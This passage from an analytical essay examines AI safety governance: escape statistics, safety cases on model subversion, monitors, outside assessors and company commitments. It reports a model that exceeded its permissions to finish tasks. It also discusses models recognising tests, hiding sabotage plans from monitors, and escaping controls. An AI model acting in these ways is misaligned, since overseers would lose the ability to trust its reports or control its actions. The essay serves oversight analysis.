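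The count doesn't show how reliable those layers are. Suppose a developer records 40 escapes in a year and none leads to serious harm. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance that an escape leads to serious harm could still be as high as 3/40, or 7.5%, which would mean three serious incidents a year at the same number of escapes. The developer could have reached the same upper limit without counting escapes, because a year without a serious incident only shows that the rate is probably below three a year.

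To do better, it has to test the remaining layers separately. If it stages 3,000 escapes and the monitor stops every one, the chance of failure after an escape is probably below 0.1%. Forty escapes a year would then lead to at most 0.04 serious incidents a year, or one in 25 years. The US nuclear regulator combines the frequency of core damage with the probability of containment failure in the same way. The result depends on whether the staged escapes resemble real ones. A model clever enough to escape on its own may also be better at avoiding the monitor than one the testers let out.

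A count of near misses depends on people reporting them, and they have little reason to if a report can count against them. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator that could penalise them. An AI developer would do better to plant some near misses and measure what share of them staff report than to set a target for fewer near misses.

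Some harms give no warning. A person who gets real help with a weapon from a model has no reason to mention it, and the conversation may look like ordinary research. A model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave would have the same record as a safe model until then, with no near misses.

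## Who checks the whole, and with what power to stop a release?

Even with good measures, a developer gets a separate result from each team, and someone has to decide whether the results together justify using or releasing the model. To decide well, that person or group needs a way to combine the results, enough independence to judge them, and the power to block the model's use or release.

### Joining the results into one argument

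Safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to introduce, are structured arguments that can join partial safety objectives. The developer must break its main claim into narrower ones, give evidence for each, and explain how that evidence supports the main claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, which suits models that can do damage before release.

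Apollo Research is to assess four claims about OpenAI's models under an agreement announced in November 2026. All four claims concern subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The table uses Apollo's claims, as thezvi quotes them, but the evidence in it is invented. Suppose the top claim is that OpenAI's staff can use a new model in their research without an unacceptable risk of subversion.

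| Claim | Evidence for it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Reviewers search the training tasks and find no reward for getting round controls | They overlooked a loophole that the model found |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | The model behaves well in 1,000 tempting situations | It recognised the tests |
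| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitors report no attempts in three months | The monitors missed them |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A monitor catches 98 of 100 models that testers told to sabotage a task | A model that chose sabotage for itself might hide its plan |

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record means little if nobody would have noticed an attempt. Suppose OpenAI's staff start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model will attempt subversion during the three months, and the monitors then report nothing:

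- If the monitors would notice 95% of models that made an attempt, the chance that this one did so falls to (0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6%.
- If they would notice only 20%, it falls to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8%.

Suppose the monitoring team's target was to catch 95 of the 100 saboteurs, and it caught 98 without cheating. But those models were following an instruction and had no reason to keep their plans out of their written reasoning. If the monitor would catch only a fifth of the models that do hide their plans, the 8% figure is the right one, and the top claim is poorly supported even though the team beat its target.

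A written safety case makes this gap easier to find, though it doesn't close it. Whoever writes out the argument has to include the step that a monitor that catches sabotage when a model is asked to commit it will also catch sabotage the model chooses to commit, and should notice that there is no evidence for this. The step is easy to miss in separate team reports because it isn't part of any team's job.

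A full case would need more than these four claims. For example, someone has to act on an alert, and the model in use has to be the one the testers examined. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.1 Astra had a tendency to exceed its permissions just to finish a task, and a model with that tendency might satisfy all four claims and still do damage.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Before restoring some access, the company built new evaluations, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. The original evaluations may have been accurate about everything they tested, but the argument for using the model also depended on them covering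 the ways a long-running model can fail.

### An aspiration for training runs

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones, as Help Net Security reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 29 September, the company proposed guidelines for this kind of training. Several of them would strengthen a case like the one in the table, according to The Indian Express:

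- Developers should clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them, which bears on whether training rewards subversion.
- They should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This would make good behaviour in evaluations more convincing.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they could, the model might learn to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose their value.
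- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them.

OpenAI also wants a live monitor that can alert a person on call and automatically pause a run.

The company hedged the proposal. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star", which is much weaker than a rule that no run may start without one. It said the cases are still less rigorous than those in aviation because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It expects the practices to change and is still working on a framework to codify them.

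The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they do not apply to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has deployed externally, but it assesses those of internal models only in some cases, where the danger comes from a model evading oversight.

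### Committees inside the companies

A safety case needs someone to judge it, and OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has, on paper, one of the clearest powers to refuse a release. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee gained the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria when OpenAI made it an independent board committee. It is not obvious how this power fits with the Preparedness Framework, in which the committee reviews decisions and the board can reverse them.

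Google DeepMind is vaguer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company naming three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it is unclear which must agree. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

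A committee with the formal power to stop a release might not use it against executives who want to launch. The best evidence that it would is a release that the chief executive wanted and the committee stopped. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company can hold a model back, but it isn't clear that the committee overruled the chief executive, since the head of safety systems, who is part of management, gave the public explanation.

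A committee can also keep its veto but lose most of its influence. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that power tends to move from the people who sign decisions to the people who select the evidence and draft the options. In Tang dynasty China, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. Over time, the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent, although he still made every final decision.

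A safety committee that meets for an afternoon and reads a summary prepared by the launch team is in a similar position. Niu's theory is about organisations in general, but its statistical evidence compares countries. Those with more capable and digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This could mean that they absorb failures quietly, as Niu suspects, or that they have fewer failures.

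The proposed remedies are still sensible. An organisation should record which evidence reached the decision-maker and give people who disagree a formal way to contest a decision. It should also separate those who improve a metric from those who judge safety by it. The safety lead in the experiments with teams of AI agents could change the work itself, an advantage most committees lack.

### Assessors from outside

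In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has come quite close to this with METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly without revealing what they cover.

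Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Even METR works at Anthropic because the company chose it, which experts quoted in the same report consider a problem for METR's independence.

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi's post and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

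| Assessor | What it examines | Length of the work | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could subvert controls, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its tests and monitors may have missed | Not stated | Not stated |
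| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Not stated | General findings, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. So if an employee warned Apollo that nobody watches a monitor at weekends, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

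OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Its critics think this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October.

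thezvi adds that the assessors have no access to the Slack messages in which staff discuss their work, and that none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, considers the agreements reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object more strongly. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had heard outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to negotiate after Altman's public promise. OpenAI has said it dismissed the three over their handling of sensitive information. They may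 have reasons to be critical of the company, but the terms OpenAI and Apollo have published support much of their complaint.

Access also has to last long enough for people to examine the evidence. The Hugging Face investigators, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators therefore relied on an intermediary to select their evidence, as Niu's emperors did.

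As OpenAI and the assessors have described them, none of these agreements gives an assessor a vote on a release. The assessors' power comes from publication. Transluce can't publish about models in internal use, so it can warn only the company about them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available test of what outside review can add. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

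One of METR's main objections was that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. However, the original report relied so much on unpublished evidence that an ordinary reader could not have checked its reasoning.

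METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published two reports on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure it considers very uncertain.

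Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable estimate was 1.9 times because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. Nobody outside the company could have made this correction from published scores.

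METR also compared Anthropic's public August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reader who relied on the public report would have underestimated how quickly the danger was growing, though the finding doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

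The public cannot check METR's conclusions very well either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He called the redactions a trade-off and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

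The argument about a road map is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably work at another. It is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead. A second independent evaluator, with access to the same evidence and no right to publish it, could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve its Risk Reports, so he was defending the secrecy of evidence that METR had used to judge one of those reports.

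The dispute bears directly on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, one test for which is a doubled rate of progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic has already crossed it. This is her own reading of the report and the policy. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on that:

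- If the old rate was 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast as that, and falls short of the threshold.
- At the top of METR's range, the new rate is 3 and the rate without AI would be 1.4. Progress is then about 2.1 times as fast, which is enough.

METR's figures are therefore consistent with either answer, at least if its 80% means what this calculation assumes. Much depends on who decides, which under the policy is Anthropic.

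### Rules and culture

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, which are among the documents outsiders use to judge the company. He resigned in October 2026 and argued in an essay for The Atlantic that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a different culture. Mint quotes him as describing a company that rushes from one launch to the next, with an approach that starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

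Robinson argued that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before building much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking. In passages quoted by thezvi, he wrote that frontier developers need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with redundant protections and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

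OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pauses of 2026 support this claim, but several of them followed incidents, and Robinson's complaint is that the company waits for problems and then solves them. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He thought the practices that had suited 2025's models could no longer prevent serious incidents.

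Robinson is one former employee and can't speak for every team. But his point about expertise is more specific than most complaints about culture, and OpenAI could answer it by naming the people it has hired from aviation or nuclear power. thezvi agrees that people determined to get round rules can always do so, but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for AI far more capable than people.

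Rules and culture also depend on each other. A better culture would have helped at Texas City, where staff ticked off safety actions as the rules required. But an outside assessor can check in a few weeks whether a company kept its agent records unaltered or ran a test before a launch, and would find it much harder to check whether engineers feel able to delay a launch. Rules that protect dissent are one way to let assessors see part of a company's culture.

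Culture is also at issue in California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove these claims, but a court can compel a company to hand over documents, so the case could bring out evidence that an invited assessor would not see.

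### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if its protections were not ready. Since February 2026 it has relied instead on published Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also explained the strategy behind the company's decisions in a reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces. Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and Amodei thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier. A company that paused alone would lose that influence while its competitors carried on.

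Amodei pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had already made. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but limited them to selected partners until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei believes this gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic can hold a model back without a formal promise. But this was the company's own choice, and outsiders could not have relied on it beforehand.

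Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is under control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi similarly complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can revise at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. He argues that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, then by Anthropic's own account it is not enough for the company to do less.

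But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a company that can rewrite its conditions for pausing might never have to pause. In 2023, Anthropic had also committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections before defining level four in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that commitment, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for level four.

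A broken promise to pause is easy to see, which gives a company more reason to keep it. It is harder to tell when a company has failed to make a "strong argument". The Risk Reports are specific enough that METR was able to find that one of them understated the pace of progress, but that finding does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. If Cotra is right that the threshold for automated research has already been passed, Amodei and McCandlish decide what to do next.
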